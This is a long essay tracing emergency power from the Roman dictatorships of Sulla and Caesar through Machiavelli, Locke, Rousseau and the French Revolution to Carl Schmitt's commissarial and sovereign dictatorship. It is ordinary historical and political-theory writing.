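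Sulla enforced the rules for holding office on other people. Quintus Lucretius Ofella, who had captured the town of Praeneste for him, insisted on standing for consul without having been quaestor or praetor, and Sulla had him killed in the middle of the forum. He then told the people a story about a ploughman who stopped work twice to pick fleas out of his shirt and burned it when they bit him again. Yet Sulla himself became consul again in 80 BC, only eight years after his first consulship.

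Then Sulla resigned. Appian writes that he offered in the forum to explain his actions to anyone who asked, dismissed his lictors and bodyguard, and walked about with a few friends while the crowd looked on in awe. One boy followed him home shouting insults, and Sulla remarked that this boy would stop the next man with such power from giving it up. He retired to the country to hunt and fish, and died in 78 BC at sixty.

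Historians have proposed dates for Sulla's resignation from the middle of 81 BC to the summer of 79 BC. François Hinard thinks he resigned within the traditional six-month limit. Ernst Badian put it no later than the first day of 80 BC. His evidence includes a speech Cicero gave in 80 BC, which describes one man's total power as past and the ordinary magistrates as back at work. Vervaet argues for early 79 BC, which would give Sulla a little over two years as dictator. Appian describes him as both dictator and consul in 80 BC. Vervaet also points out that sending away his lictors would have meant little if Sulla was about to get new ones as consul.

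Vervaet's date seems the best supported, although Cicero was there and Appian wrote more than two centuries later. Cicero's words fit a dictator who had let normal government resume but had not yet left office, and Vervaet thinks Sulla staged this kind of gradual return.

Appian finds Sulla's resignation almost incredible, but he also gives a reason that makes it easier to believe. In Italy, 120,000 men who had served under Sulla lived on land or money he had given them, and their safety depended on his. Sulla therefore still had most of the protection that an army provides after he gave up the office.

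His laws were less secure. In 78 BC one of the consuls, Marcus Aemilius Lepidus, wanted to annul some of them, while the other, Quintus Lutatius Catulus, defended them. Devereaux writes that Sulla's former lieutenants dismantled his reforms, and he dates the repeal of key provisions to before Sulla's death. That seems too early for the most important provision, the limits on the tribunes, which were Sulla's main restraint on popular politics and lasted about eleven years. The tribunes regained the right to seek higher office in 75 BC and their full powers in 70 BC, under the consuls Pompey and Crassus, who had both fought for Sulla.

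### Caesar's dictatorships

Julius Caesar commanded an army in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC. In January 49 BC he led it into Italy against the Senate and Pompey, and over the next five years he became dictator five times.

| Dictatorship | Start | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49 BC | Resigned after eleven days |
| Second | About October 48 BC | One year |
| Third | About April 46 BC | One year, the first of ten annual terms |
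| Fourth | April 45 BC | The second annual term, cut short early in 44 BC |
| Perpetual | Between 26 January and 15 February 44 BC | Until his death on 15 March |

Modern accounts disagree about the length of Caesar's terms as dictator. Devereaux presumes that Caesar had his appointment renewed every six months, but the ancient texts that Broughton collects do not support this. Plutarch and Cassius Dio both say the second dictatorship lasted a year. Dio then reports a ten-year grant in 46 BC, while an anonymous history of Caesar's war in Spain calls him dictator for the third time and "designated" dictator for the fourth. Broughton therefore takes the grant to mean ten numbered one-year terms, arranged in advance, which explains both the ten-year grant and the numbered titles.

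Mommsen thought Caesar's second dictatorship had no fixed length, like Sulla's, because Caesar still used the title "dictator for the second time" in 46 BC. Broughton replies that some of Caesar's coins bear the title of consul for the third time but not that of dictator, which suggests a gap between his second and third dictatorships.

The appointments also became more regular for a while. A praetor carried a special law for Caesar's first dictatorship while Caesar was besieging Massilia, modern Marseille. Caesar used his eleven days in office to relieve debtors, bring back exiles and hold the consular elections, then stepped down. After he defeated Pompey at Pharsalus, his fellow consul Servilius named him dictator a second time, much as earlier consuls had named dictators. Broughton thinks the causa of the second and third dictatorships was probably the old military one rather than Sulla's.

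The ordinary offices did little to check Caesar. Suetonius, as quoted in Key to Umbria, writes that in 45 BC Caesar held elections only for the tribunes and the plebeian aediles (minor city officials), and appointed prefects instead of praetors to run Rome. The Senate also gave him the tribunes' legal immunity, so anyone who insulted him became an outlaw.

### "Perpetuo", the murder and Antony's law

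Early in 44 BC Caesar replaced his fourth term with a dictatorship *perpetuo*, which most people translate as "for life" but Wilson translates as "without interruption". On his reading, Caesar meant to keep his powers for as long as he saw fit, and might one day have resigned and passed them to an heir.

Vervaet treats the new office as one that would last until Caesar died or unexpectedly chose to resign. In practice this is close to Wilson's reading, since both leave the decision to Caesar. The difference from Sulla's dictatorship is more important, because a critic could in principle tell Sulla that he had finished his task, however vague it was, but could not tell a perpetual dictator the same.

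Caesar gained little time from the change. His ten terms would have run until 36 BC, when he would have been in his sixties. But the ten-year grant had an end date, and Devereaux suspects that many of Caesar's own supporters had been hoping he would resign, as Sulla had. Devereaux thinks the new title drove the conspirators to act.

Caesar probably took the title of perpetual dictator before he was publicly offered a diadem, the headband of a Greek king, at the festival of the Lupercalia on 15 February. Broughton, following Cicero, dates the perpetual dictatorship before the festival, whereas Devereaux has Caesar take the title after the offer had gone badly. On 15 March, a few days before Caesar was due to leave for a war in the East, a group of senators stabbed him to death. He had been perpetual dictator for four to seven weeks.

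Mark Antony, who was consul and Caesar's former master of the horse, then had the dictatorship abolished. Burden-Strevens's *The Republican Dictatorship* shows from Dio's account that the law forbade anyone to be dictator again, laid curses on anyone who proposed it and made the proposal punishable by death. Even Cicero, who loathed Antony, praised the law.

Dio writes that in abolishing the dictatorship the Romans behaved as if the disgrace lay in the title, when it came from armed force and the character of the man who held it. The events of 43 BC support his view. Antony, Lepidus (the praetor of 49 BC) and Caesar's heir Octavian became a board of three "to reconstitute the republic", which had been Sulla's task as dictator. They avoided his title but began proscriptions of their own.

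### Why the office became dangerous

The cases of Sulla and Caesar suggest that a time limit did not determine whether a dictator gave up power. Sulla resigned even though his dictatorship had no end date. Caesar held numbered one-year terms, but he could get as many as he wanted because the men who could refuse him another depended on him.

Sulla and Caesar owed their power more to their armies than to the office of dictator. Both marched on Rome before they became dictators, Sulla as consul in 88 BC and as proconsul in 83, and Caesar as proconsul in 49. Each man already controlled the city when he took the title, so even a perfectly enforced limit on the dictatorship would have come too late. The limits that mattered were those on military commands, and Devereaux shows how far these had weakened. Gaius Marius commanded armies continuously from 107 to 100 BC. By 83 BC Sulla had led the same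 soldiers for more than five years, and they had good reason to fear prosecution if he lost. Caesar had led his army in Gaul for nine years.

According to Devereaux, Sulla made this worse by requiring consuls to stay in Italy, which left the Senate even more dependent on special long commands abroad. But shorter commands would have been risky too, because taking power away from a general with a loyal army could set off violence. Sulla first marched on Rome because his enemies had revoked his command. A term limit on a command works only if it takes effect before the soldiers are willing to follow their general against the state.

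Sulla's precedent also mattered, mostly because it gave Caesar a method. Sulla had used a special law to become a dictator with unheard-of powers, and his own laws could not stop a later general from doing the same. But the precedent does not explain why anyone obeyed, and at first it discouraged imitation. In 54 BC the consular elections collapsed amid bribery charges, and rumours spread of a dictatorship for Pompey. Cicero wrote to his friend Atticus that there was a whiff of dictatorship in the air. In 52 BC the Romans made Pompey sole consul instead, which put one man in charge without the hated title of dictator.

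Burden-Strevens reconstructs a larger theory that Cassius Dio built on this distrust. Dio, a monarchist, thought a republic could survive only if it could turn to one ruler for short periods. In his account, Romans would not accept a dictator after Sulla, and an office limited to Italy and to six months was useless for governing an empire. They therefore handed out large commands that were less limited than the old dictatorship. Dio sets out the argument in a debate of 67 BC over giving Pompey a three-year command across the Mediterranean to fight pirates. His speaker Catulus, who had defended Sulla's laws, suggests a dictator but admits that people can no longer bear even the name.

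Catulus is an odd choice of speaker for this argument, and the speech is largely Dio's own work. No other surviving account of the debate mentions a dictatorship. The historian Gianpaolo Urso thinks Sulla's terrible reputation dates mostly from the time of the emperors. But Cicero wrote his letters of 54 BC as the rumours spread, and the earliest show alarm about a dictatorship before Pompey's name came up. They are evidence of alarm among the political class, not among Romans in general, since Cicero also reports that the people did not care.

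The Romans' distrust of dictators was real, but it came too late to have started the trouble. Marius had held his long command and Sulla had marched on Rome before anyone had a reason to hate dictators. Distrust better explains why the Romans could not repair the old office afterwards, when a commander appointed for one task and a few months might have been safer than what they got.

In 22 BC, during a famine, the Romans wanted a dictator again, although they already had an emperor. A crowd shut the senators in their meeting house, threatened to burn it down, and brought a dictator's 24 bundles of rods to Octavian, now called Augustus. He took charge of the grain supply but refused the dictatorship, and tore his clothes when the crowd would not listen. Dio thought he was right to refuse, because he already had more power than a dictator and the title would only have made people hate him.

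## From Machiavelli to the state-of-siege laws, 1531 to 1851

After Caesar, republics had to decide whether the Roman dictatorship was worth copying. Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine official and political writer, thought it was. His *Discourses on Livy*, published in 1531, four years after his death, drew a general rule from the Roman office about how republics should prepare for emergencies.

### Machiavelli's case for a dictator

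An unidentified earlier writer had blamed Caesar's tyranny on the dictatorship because the office gave him a respectable title. In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of the *Discourses*, Machiavelli replies that Caesar would have found another title, since "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". The board of three that took power in 43 BC supports this argument, because it ruled without the title of dictator. Machiavelli blames Rome's ruin on long commands.

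Machiavelli gives three reasons why the earlier dictators did no harm. They held power briefly, and only for the task that had made a dictator necessary. They could decide alone and punish without appeal, but they could not take authority away from the Senate or the people, or replace the city's old institutions with new ones. And the Roman people were not yet corrupt, so no citizen could gather the money and followers needed to seize more power. All this assumes that the dictator took office by the republic's regular procedure, since he thinks the harm comes from authority that citizens take for themselves.

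He also argues that republics cannot do without such an office. Their ordinary procedures are slow because no council or magistrate can act alone and reaching agreement takes time. In an emergency, a republic with no provision for one must either keep to its rules and perish or break them to survive. Breaking them may work the first time, but people get used to it, and someone later uses the same excuse to break them for a bad purpose. Machiavelli gives Venice as a modern example of a republic that had prepared, since a few citizens there could decide urgent matters without further consultation. Geuna (2015), in *Machiavelli and the problem of dictatorship*, names the Venetian Council of Ten as one of the bodies Machiavelli had in mind.

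The decemvirs are an awkward case for this theory. In 451 BC, by the traditional date, the Romans freely elected ten men to write a code of laws, and in their second year the ten became tyrants. Machiavelli, in *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, answers that a free vote makes such power safe only if the people also limit it. A dictator could not abolish the consuls, the tribunes or the Senate, and they kept watch on him. When the Romans appointed the ten, they abolished the consuls and tribunes, allowed no appeal and handed over the people's own power to make laws. Machiavelli also considers it dangerous to grant anyone unrestricted authority for a year or more.

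This answer weakens one of his three reasons. He now holds that an uncorrupted people is no protection, because absolute authority corrupts a people very quickly and wins supporters for whoever holds it. If so, most of the safety comes from the magistrates who remain in office, which is close to Devereaux's explanation of why no early dictator kept power.

Machiavelli may also have allowed a dictator some lawmaking. Van den Berge reports de Wilde's point, in *Why Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and not Harm, to the Roman Republic* (2018), that Machiavelli does not rule out that a dictator may need new laws to bring the state back to normal and to its first principles. The passage on the decemvirs seems to contradict this, since it denies that a dictator could "suppress the Senatorial order and make new laws", though Machiavelli may mean only laws that would abolish the Senate. If de Wilde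 is right, whether a dictator may make a new law depends on its purpose, which a dictator can easily misdescribe, as Sulla could have done by saying that all his laws returned Rome to its first principles.

### What ends the power

Three later accounts of emergency power differ most over how it ends. The French jurist Jean Bodin gave his in *The six books of a common-weale* (1576), the English philosopher John Locke in the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), and Rousseau in *The Dictatorship*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762).

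| Writer | Where the power comes from | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavelli | Appointment under a standing rule | A short term, with other magistrates still in place |
| Bodin | A commission from the sovereign | The end of the task, or recall at any time |
| Locke | The executive's own discretion | A law that limits it or, failing that, popular resistance |
| Rousseau | A special act to save the state | A short fixed term that nobody may extend |

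Bodin distinguishes an office from a commission. The sovereign, meaning the person or body with the highest authority in the state, creates an office by a standing law, and the office outlives whoever holds it. A commission covers one extraordinary job, and the commissioner must keep to its exact terms. It ends if whoever granted it revokes it or dies. Bodin compares an office to a lease, which the owner cannot end before its term is up, and a commission to a loan that the lender can call in at any time. For Bodin, a Roman dictator held a commission and so never owned the power he used, though Grotius later took the opposite view.

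The Roman example fits the definition badly, because Rome had no regular way to recall a dictator who did his job poorly. Recall also requires someone who still has the power to do it. Bodin describes how the Florentines gave ten commissioners absolute power to reorganise their republic and suspended every other magistracy. A clique then made a show of resigning but kept control of the government. He concludes that suspending all the ordinary magistracies is gravely dangerous except in a monarchy, presumably because a king can still revoke the commission.

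In Locke's theory, an emergency requires no special appointment because the executive already has prerogative, the power to act for the public good where the law gives no direction, and sometimes against the law. Locke thinks the executive needs this power because legislatures are slow and not always in session, and no law can foresee everything. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading to others. The executive decides whether there is an emergency, how to respond and when it is over. The people's representatives can limit prerogative by law, but if a ruler abuses it and keeps the legislature from meeting, Locke holds that no judge on earth can decide between the ruler and the people. The people may then "appeal to heaven", by which he means resist.

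Locke shares Machiavelli's worry about precedent. He observes that good princes have been the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because worse successors claim the same freedom to act. Machiavelli wanted to write the emergency power into the constitution beforehand. Locke leaves it undefined, which is flexible, but the people limit it only after they have seen someone misuse it.

Rousseau distinguishes two degrees of danger. In the lesser, the state concentrates executive power in one or two people, and the laws stay in force. In the greater, the laws themselves prevent the state from saving itself, so it names a supreme ruler who silences them all and suspends the people's lawmaking for a moment. Even this ruler "can do anything, except make laws". According to *Roman dictatorship in the French Revolution* (de Wilde 2020), Rousseau sets this limit because he treats lawmaking as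 the mark of the people's sovereignty. A dictator who made laws would be claiming to speak for the people.

Earlier writers had tied the dictatorship to a mixed constitution, in which nobles and people balance each other. Pasquino, in *Between Machiavelli and Carl Schmitt*, suggests that Rousseau separated the dictatorship from that kind of constitution and so made the office available to modern democracy.

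Rousseau illustrates his rule with Cicero, who as consul in 63 BC put conspirators to death without trial under the Senate's ultimate decree. Rousseau thinks the Romans should have named a dictator, who could have crushed the conspiracy lawfully. He also holds that the Romans were right both to honour Cicero as a liberator and to punish him for breaking the law.

The fixed term is the doubtful part of Rousseau's scheme, because a war or an epidemic can last for years. He argues that a crisis soon destroys the state or passes, and that afterwards the dictatorship becomes "either tyrannical or idle". If the term runs out during the crisis and nobody may extend it, the state has to break its own rule or continue without a dictator, which is the choice Machiavelli wanted to spare republics. The ban on lawmaking is also a drawback, because a dictator who could not even propose a law could hardly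 have made the compromise that calmed Rome in 368 BC.

Rousseau's contemporary Gabriel Bonnot de Mably worried more about the lasting effects of an emergency. He thought people who had just won a war would be too happy to notice the damage to their constitution. According to de Wilde, Mably therefore proposed a fundamental law requiring the legislature to examine and repair the government at the end of every war. He wrote this in 1758, but it was not published until 1788.

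### Sieyès and the Convention of 1793

Within a year of that publication France was in revolution, and politicians were soon accusing each other of wanting to be dictator. De Wilde traces their hostility to dictatorship back to Montesquieu, the best-known French writer on Rome. He had praised the office as the Senate's means of holding back the common people, so it had little appeal in a revolution made in the people's name. Lafayette, who commanded the national guard, was accused in 1790. In September 1792 Danton and Couthon demanded death for anyone who proposed a dictatorship, a penalty much like the one in Antony's law in Rome.

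The radical journalist Jean-Paul Marat nevertheless called in 1790 for an elected dictator who would hold power for three days and punish the revolution's enemies. He later suggested attaching a ball and chain to the dictator's feet so that the people could always reach him. Marat understood that a dictator must remain weaker than whoever can dismiss him. But the dictator's task was to eliminate "traitors", with no appeal, and he could have killed a great many people in three days.

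Sieyès had already shown how a body could claim unlimited power without the hated title of dictator. *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789) separated ordinary representatives, who work under a constitution, from extraordinary ones, whom the nation sends to make one. The extraordinary representatives exercise constituent power, so no constitution binds them while they do so. Earlier theories of emergency power had all assumed an existing order that appointed the holder and would outlast him, but Sieyès's extraordinary representatives needed no such order. Their power was still limited, because their job ended once they had made the constitution.

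The National Convention met in September 1792, as the monarchy fell, to write a constitution for a republic. It finished one in June 1793, and the voters approved it that summer. Under Sieyès's theory, the Convention should then have given way to the new institutions. But France was fighting much of Europe as well as rebels at home. On 10 October 1793 the Convention set the constitution aside before it took effect and declared the government "revolutionary until the peace".

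The phrase reads like a commission with a definite end, and peace is easier to recognise than Sulla's reconstituted republic. But the Convention also directed the war, so it strongly influenced when peace would come. Nor could it restore the constitution it had suspended, because no government had yet operated under that constitution. Schmitt later made the Convention his main example of sovereign dictatorship, while de Wilde objects that the Jacobins, the radical party that dominated the Convention, never used the term and rejected dictatorship altogether.

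The Committee of Public Safety, which the Convention had set up in April 1793, held much of the daily power. Bertrand Barère defended the committee in a speech that month. He argued that it was not a dictatorship because it answered to the Convention and could not make laws, two limits that Rousseau would have recognised. Barère added that the only legitimate dictatorship was the Convention's own, because through it the nation ruled itself. But the Convention could suspend laws and also make them, a combination that Rousseau had ruled out.

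Robespierre, the committee's most prominent member, preferred Cicero to any dictator as a model. In de Wilde's account, he used Cicero's executions to defend arrests outside the law, arguing that public safety had required them and the people had approved afterwards. Rousseau had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same story. Later approval is a poor safeguard because it cannot save people who have already been killed, and the government can silence those who would refuse it.

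The Convention did prove able to remove the committee. On 27 July 1794 it turned against Robespierre, who was guillotined the next day. The Convention itself stayed in power for another fifteen months and wrote a different constitution, and the constitution of 1793 never took effect. Peace did not end the Convention's power, since France was still at war with Austria and Britain when it dissolved in October 1795.

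### The laws of 1849 and 1851

The Revolution also produced a more limited device, the state of siege, in which the army took over the powers of the civil authorities. A decree of 8 July 1791 on fortresses and military posts introduced it. That winter Robespierre warned that a "new Caesar" among the generals could use the state of siege against the people. According to de Wilde, the constitutional lawyer Théodore Reinach concluded almost a century later that the decree contained the seeds of the whole mechanism of modern dictatorship.

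Nineteenth-century legislators tried to make this mechanism safe by defining it in advance. Schmitt's 1926 article in Endnotes takes the French law of 9 August 1849 and the Prussian law of 4 June 1851 as typical. Under such laws, executive power passed to a military commander or a civilian commissioner, who could issue decrees. The government could suspend constitutional protections for personal freedom, the home, the press and associations. Some crimes carried heavier penalties, and special courts could try them.

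The French law listed the army's powers, which were to search homes by day or night, expel non-residents, collect weapons, and ban publications and meetings that it thought likely to cause disorder. Citizens kept every constitutional right that the law did not expressly suspend. The Prussian law instead listed by number the articles of the constitution that could be suspended, including those on personal liberty, the home, the press and assembly. Neither law gave officials a legal basis for measures outside its list. Locke's prerogative and the Roman formula for a military crisis could not provide such a limit.

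The two laws differed more over who controlled the emergency. In France only the National Assembly could declare a state of siege, unless it was not sitting, in which case the president could. Only the Assembly could lift a state of siege that it had declared or prolonged. In Prussia the ministry declared a state of siege during unrest, and army commanders could declare one in wartime. The government then had to account to parliament, but did not need parliament's consent to begin or end the state of siege.

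The French arrangement was the better design, but it lasted little more than two years. On 2 December 1851 President Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, dissolved the National Assembly and declared a state of siege in Paris in the same decree. Troops occupied the Assembly's building and arrested deputies who met elsewhere to resist, and Bonaparte became emperor a year later.

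## Carl Schmitt's two kinds of dictatorship, 1921 to 1928

Carl Schmitt had practical experience of emergency law before he wrote *Dictatorship*. From 1915 he served in Munich on the military staff that administered martial law in Bavaria, and in 1916 he published an essay on dictatorship and the state of siege. In April 1919 revolutionaries proclaimed a soviet republic in the city, and his office was at the centre of the army's resistance to it. Michael Hoelzl and Graham Ward describe this background in their introduction to the book's English translation (2014).

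Schmitt opens *Die Diktatur* (1921) by complaining that the word "dictator" is used carelessly. Nineteenth-century writers had applied it to Napoleon, Bismarck, Disraeli and even Pope Pius IX. They meant that one person ruled through a centralised state with the people's real or supposed consent, which is also the usual meaning of Caesarism. Schmitt thinks that people who confuse dictatorship with Caesarism overlook the main feature of a dictator, that he acts on a commission.

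### The ruler's agent

Schmitt takes the idea of a commission from Bodin and traces it through the practice of popes and princes. These rulers sent out agents, or commissars, to do extraordinary jobs, often against the old rights of the estates (assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns). One of his examples is Duke Maximilian of Bavaria, who acted as the emperor's commissar against rebels in Bohemia. Such an agent could override local rights and use force, but he acted on behalf of the ruler who sent him, and his authority lapsed as soon as that ruler chose to act himself.

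In an absolute monarchy, the dictator and the sovereign were different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the monarch's agent used dictatorial methods but could not decide that the situation called for them. The monarch could decide that, but he was not a dictator, because he acted on his own authority and his subjects expected him to govern by law most of the time. Schmitt adds that a monarch goes on ruling whether or not any particular enemy is defeated, because he does not hold power in order to finish a job.

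Schmitt compares dictatorship to self-defence. The law lets people fight off an attacker without listing the blows they may strike, because the right response depends on the attack. Similarly, a dictator may do whatever his task requires, but no more, so the limits on his authority depend on how the task is worded. An order to make the state secure, unlike an order to rescue one army from one valley, hardly limits him.

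The same reasoning explains how a commissarial dictator can break the law for the law's sake. Legal rules presuppose a fairly normal situation, and a court can't do much during a battle outside. The dictator suspends the constitution for a time, perhaps only in one region, to restore the conditions in which it can work. The constitution remains valid during the suspension. Schmitt credits Abraham Lincoln above all with this argument.

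But Schmitt denies that a good purpose alone makes a dictatorship lawful, since anyone can break the law and claim to be saving it. A dictator also needs authorisation from someone with the legal power to suspend the law. On this view, a general who saves the republic without a commission is not a commissarial dictator, even if he deserves to be honoured.

### An agent of the people

According to Schmitt, Rousseau kept the commissioned agent but replaced the monarch with the people. In Rousseau's republic, ministers, deputies and dictators all hold commissions from the people, who have no contract with them and can dismiss them at will. They must carry out the general will, which is what the people as a body want for the common good. For Rousseau, the general will is always right, but a corrupt majority may fail to recognise it. Schmitt points out that a virtuous minority can then claim to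 know what the majority really wants and use force to make the majority free.

Schmitt then compares two figures in *The Social Contract*, the legislator and the dictator. The legislator is a wise founder who drafts laws for a new state but cannot enact them, because the people must vote on them. The dictator can do anything except make laws. Schmitt argues that a commissarial dictatorship becomes a sovereign one when the legislator is given the dictator's power. Rousseau kept the two roles apart, but Sieyès's theory of constituent power made it possible to join them.

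A revolutionary assembly can claim that the nation sent it to make a constitution. In theory, the assembly is then a completely dependent agent, because the nation owes it nothing and can overrule it at any time. But the nation has no procedure for giving instructions. Schmitt thinks the nation cannot have one, because a will with a fixed legal form is already a constituted power, like a parliament. The people's will must therefore stay vague, and the assembly has to work out for itself what the people want.

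The assembly now holds both sovereignty and dictatorship. It decides when to set the law aside, as the absolute monarch did, but it acts in someone else's name, as the monarch's agent did. Schmitt's German preface describes a dictator who dictates even to whoever commissioned him, yet still draws his legitimacy from them. The English translation of this passage mistakenly calls the people's power "constituted" where the German has "constituting". Schmitt's main example is the National Convention, which shelved its own constitution in 1793.

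Schmitt does not count every revolutionary ruler as a sovereign dictator. Oliver Cromwell commanded the English army under a commission from the Long Parliament, and Schmitt regards him as a commissarial dictator until April 1653, when he dissolved the body that had commissioned him. After that, Schmitt calls him simply a sovereign, because Cromwell believed his mission came from God and did not make his power depend on the people.

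This distinction is thin, since the Convention's opponents could not get a ruling from an unorganised nation any more than Cromwell's opponents could get one from God. Schmitt answers that the people, unlike God, are on earth and can act at any time. They can, but only by rebelling or voting, and a sovereign dictator decides whether to hold a vote.

### Who decides that the people are free

Schmitt's 1926 article in Endnotes shows how differently sovereign dictatorships can turn out. His ordinary cases are the French assembly of 1848 and the Weimar assembly of 1919. The Weimar assembly began work on 6 February 1919, and its constitution was in effect by 11 August. This sovereign dictatorship lasted a few days over six months, close to the traditional maximum for a Roman dictator. The assembly had a definite document to produce, and voters had chosen its members.

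The revolutionary party makes a much vaguer promise, to rule until the people are free, and Schmitt admits that it "itself decides when this state of affairs has come into effect". He mentions this only in passing, but it removes the one limit on the party's power, because the party's commission comes from the people and the party decides when they are fit to be consulted about it.

Schmitt sets out the reasoning in his 1921 book. The people may be unable to exercise their constituent power because of foreign war, counter-revolution, general confusion or deliberate manipulation. Someone must first remove these obstacles, and until then nobody can know what the people want. A party that reasons like this can dismiss any election defeat as proof that the obstacles are still there.

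Schmitt had the Bolsheviks in mind. He notes in *Dictatorship* that Lenin and Trotsky justified force by the direction of history. In their view, the middle class was doomed and was blocking a development that would otherwise happen by itself, so the rising class could push it aside. Acting for a future communist society goes further than claiming to act for the people, because only living people can object to what someone does in their name.

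### Four questions to ask of an emergency ruler

Schmitt did not provide a checklist, but his distinction yields four questions:

- Does the authority that granted the power still exist, and can it act?
- Has the holder suspended the constitution or replaced it?
- What counts as normal, and did that condition exist before the emergency?
- Who certifies that normality has returned?

The first question comes from Schmitt's final formula, in which a commissarial dictator is the agent of a constituted power and a sovereign dictator is the agent of a constituent power. A constituted power, such as a senate or a parliament, has members, a meeting place and a procedure, so it can contradict its agent as long as it is able to meet. A parliament whose members are in prison still exists in law, but it cannot meet.

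Schmitt made the question about the constitution harder to answer in his foreword to the second edition, published in 1928. He attacked lawyers who thought that the president's emergency powers could not affect any article of the Weimar constitution except those it expressly let him suspend. One of the constitution's 181 articles declared Germany a republic, and another let civil servants see their personnel files. Schmitt found it absurd to protect both equally, because a dictator might have to break a minor article to save the constitution as a whole.

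Schmitt was right that the two articles differ in importance. But someone then has to decide which articles make up the real constitution. If the holder of emergency power decides, he can dismantle it one article at a time, claiming at each step that he is saving it.

Schmitt acknowledges that normality can mean either the constitution in force before the crisis or a political ideal. People can check the record to see what the old constitution was, but they have only the ruler's description of an ideal. Revolutionaries regard the existing order itself as the emergency.

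Schmitt's definitions do not require anyone but the dictator to certify the end, so the fourth question is a better test of how dangerous a dictatorship is than of which kind it is.

| Case | Does the grantor survive? | What happens to the constitution? | What counts as normal? | Who certifies the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnatus, 458 BC | Yes, the Senate and magistrates | Some limits suspended | The trapped army is safe | Cincinnatus, in plain view |
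| Sulla, from 82 BC | Mostly in name | Same offices, new rules | A republic of Sulla's design | Sulla |
| Weimar assembly, 1919 | No, the monarchy has fallen | Old one gone, new one in preparation | A new constitution in force | The assembly, by adopting a text |
| Revolutionary party | No | Abolished | The people can freely express their will | The party |

#### Cincinnatus

In the traditional story, Cincinnatus is a commissarial dictator on the first three questions. The institutions that had called him from his farm were still there when he finished. He made the rescued consul serve under him, a severe blow to that consul's authority, but he did not change the consulship itself. His task was to free a trapped army, so he was restoring a state of affairs everyone remembered from a few weeks earlier.

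The answer to the fourth question is less comfortable, because Cincinnatus decided for himself when to resign. This did little harm, since all Rome could see that the army was home. A dictator can safely decide when his own task is finished if other people can easily tell when he is wrong.

#### Sulla

Sulla claimed to restore the republic while rewriting its constitution, and Schmitt never explicitly classifies him as a commissarial or sovereign dictator. Schmitt says in *Dictatorship* that the contrast between the two kinds is already visible in how Sulla and Caesar differed from the early dictators. In the 1926 article he adds that Sulla and Caesar shared only the title with the old office. Both remarks suggest that Schmitt considered Sulla a sovereign dictator.

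Schmitt's history, however, suggests that Sulla's dictatorship was commissarial. Schmitt dates the idea of sovereign dictatorship to the eighteenth century because it depends on the constituent power of the people. Sulla held power under the lex Valeria, a law passed by an assembly, which is the kind of authority a commissarial dictator would cite. He did not claim to be carrying out the unformed will of the Roman nation.

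Schmitt also discusses an older type, the "dictatorship of reformation", in which an existing authority, such as a pope or a prince, orders a sweeping reform, so that the new order comes from the same source as the old one. Sulla would belong here if the Romans had freely asked him to rewrite their constitution. But Appian calls the vote a pretence, and Sulla's army had just captured the city where it was held, so the new order came from the army.

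Sulla's dictatorship is best classified as commissarial in form and sovereign in substance. His task was to write laws, and he could put citizens to death without appeal. He therefore combined the legislator's job with the dictator's power, which is how Schmitt describes the step from commissarial to sovereign dictatorship. Sulla lacked the modern theory that would have justified this combination.

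Sulla still counts as a sovereign dictator, although he claimed to be restoring the republic. He kept the Senate, the consuls and the tribunes, but a republic in which a former tribune could hold no other office was his own invention. His resignation is also consistent with sovereign dictatorship, because Schmitt regards both kinds as temporary, and a sovereign dictator's task ends once he has founded a new order.

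### The sovereign in *Political Theology*

In 1921 Schmitt insisted that a dictator needs authorisation from some supreme authority. A year later, he discussed that authority in *Political Theology*. Its first sentence, as McCormick translates it in *Emergency Powers*, is "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception". An exception is a situation so abnormal that ordinary law cannot deal with it.

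As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Schmitt's argument, general rules do not apply themselves, so somebody has to decide what they mean in a particular case. Rules also need normal conditions, and no legislator can foresee every way those might break down. So somebody must be able to suspend the whole legal order and restore normality by force. Whoever can do this is the sovereign, even if the constitution gives him no such right.

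One objection is that the law can settle who decides without creating a sovereign. Legal systems contain rules about who makes the final decision on each matter, as well as rules about what people may do. A city's charter can leave it to the council to declare a flood, to the mayor to seize boats and to a court to settle compensation. All three make final decisions, some of them no doubt mistaken, but none is above the charter.

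Schmitt replies that this works only in normal times. In real chaos, he thinks, the usual officials following the usual rules would produce haphazard results and get in the way of anyone trying to end the crisis. He holds that the law can at most name the person who decides, without telling that person what to decide. The critics can answer that legislators do write conditions and limits for emergencies, as the French and Prussian laws on the state of siege show. They can also point out that many Western democracies today plainly have law even though nobody in them could suspend the entire legal order.

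The objection refutes the claim that every legal order contains a hidden sovereign. The encyclopedia suggests a more modest reading, in which Schmitt means that a legal system loses its legitimacy once no sovereign guarantees normal conditions. This reading is harder to refute, but mainly because it is hard to say what would count as evidence for it.

Schmitt has a point about the limits of written rules. The French law on the state of siege did not stop Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte's coup of 1851. By the standard of Schmitt's 1921 book, Bonaparte had no commission for the coup, but under the 1922 book his success made him sovereign, so it no longer matters who had authorised him.

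According to the encyclopedia, a sovereign's attempt to suspend the law will fail unless he acts in line with the views of a large and powerful part of society. He therefore has obligations of a sort, but only to the people whose help he needs.

Schmitt drew on his 1921 book to try to make this sovereign compatible with democracy. If the people hold constituent power, they exercise sovereignty whenever they found a democratic constitution, and a sovereign dictator decides on the exception in their name. *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism* highlights Schmitt's neglected idea that the people continue to exist "next to" the constitution once it is in force, and likens them to Locke's people, who judge how a ruler has used his prerogative. But Locke turned to the people as a check on the ruler, while Schmitt's sovereign dictator speaks for them.

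### The criticisms of McCormick and Agamben

McCormick accuses Schmitt of falling into the confusion he had set out to correct. According to *From Constitutional Technique to Caesarist Ploy* (2004), Schmitt first separates dictatorship from Caesarism and then merges them, cryptically at the end of the 1921 book, more directly in his next book, and unequivocally over the rest of his Weimar career. LSE's *Book Review Dictatorship by Carl Schmitt* makes the related point that the commissarial and sovereign kinds soon "coalesce" into the single concept of sovereignty.

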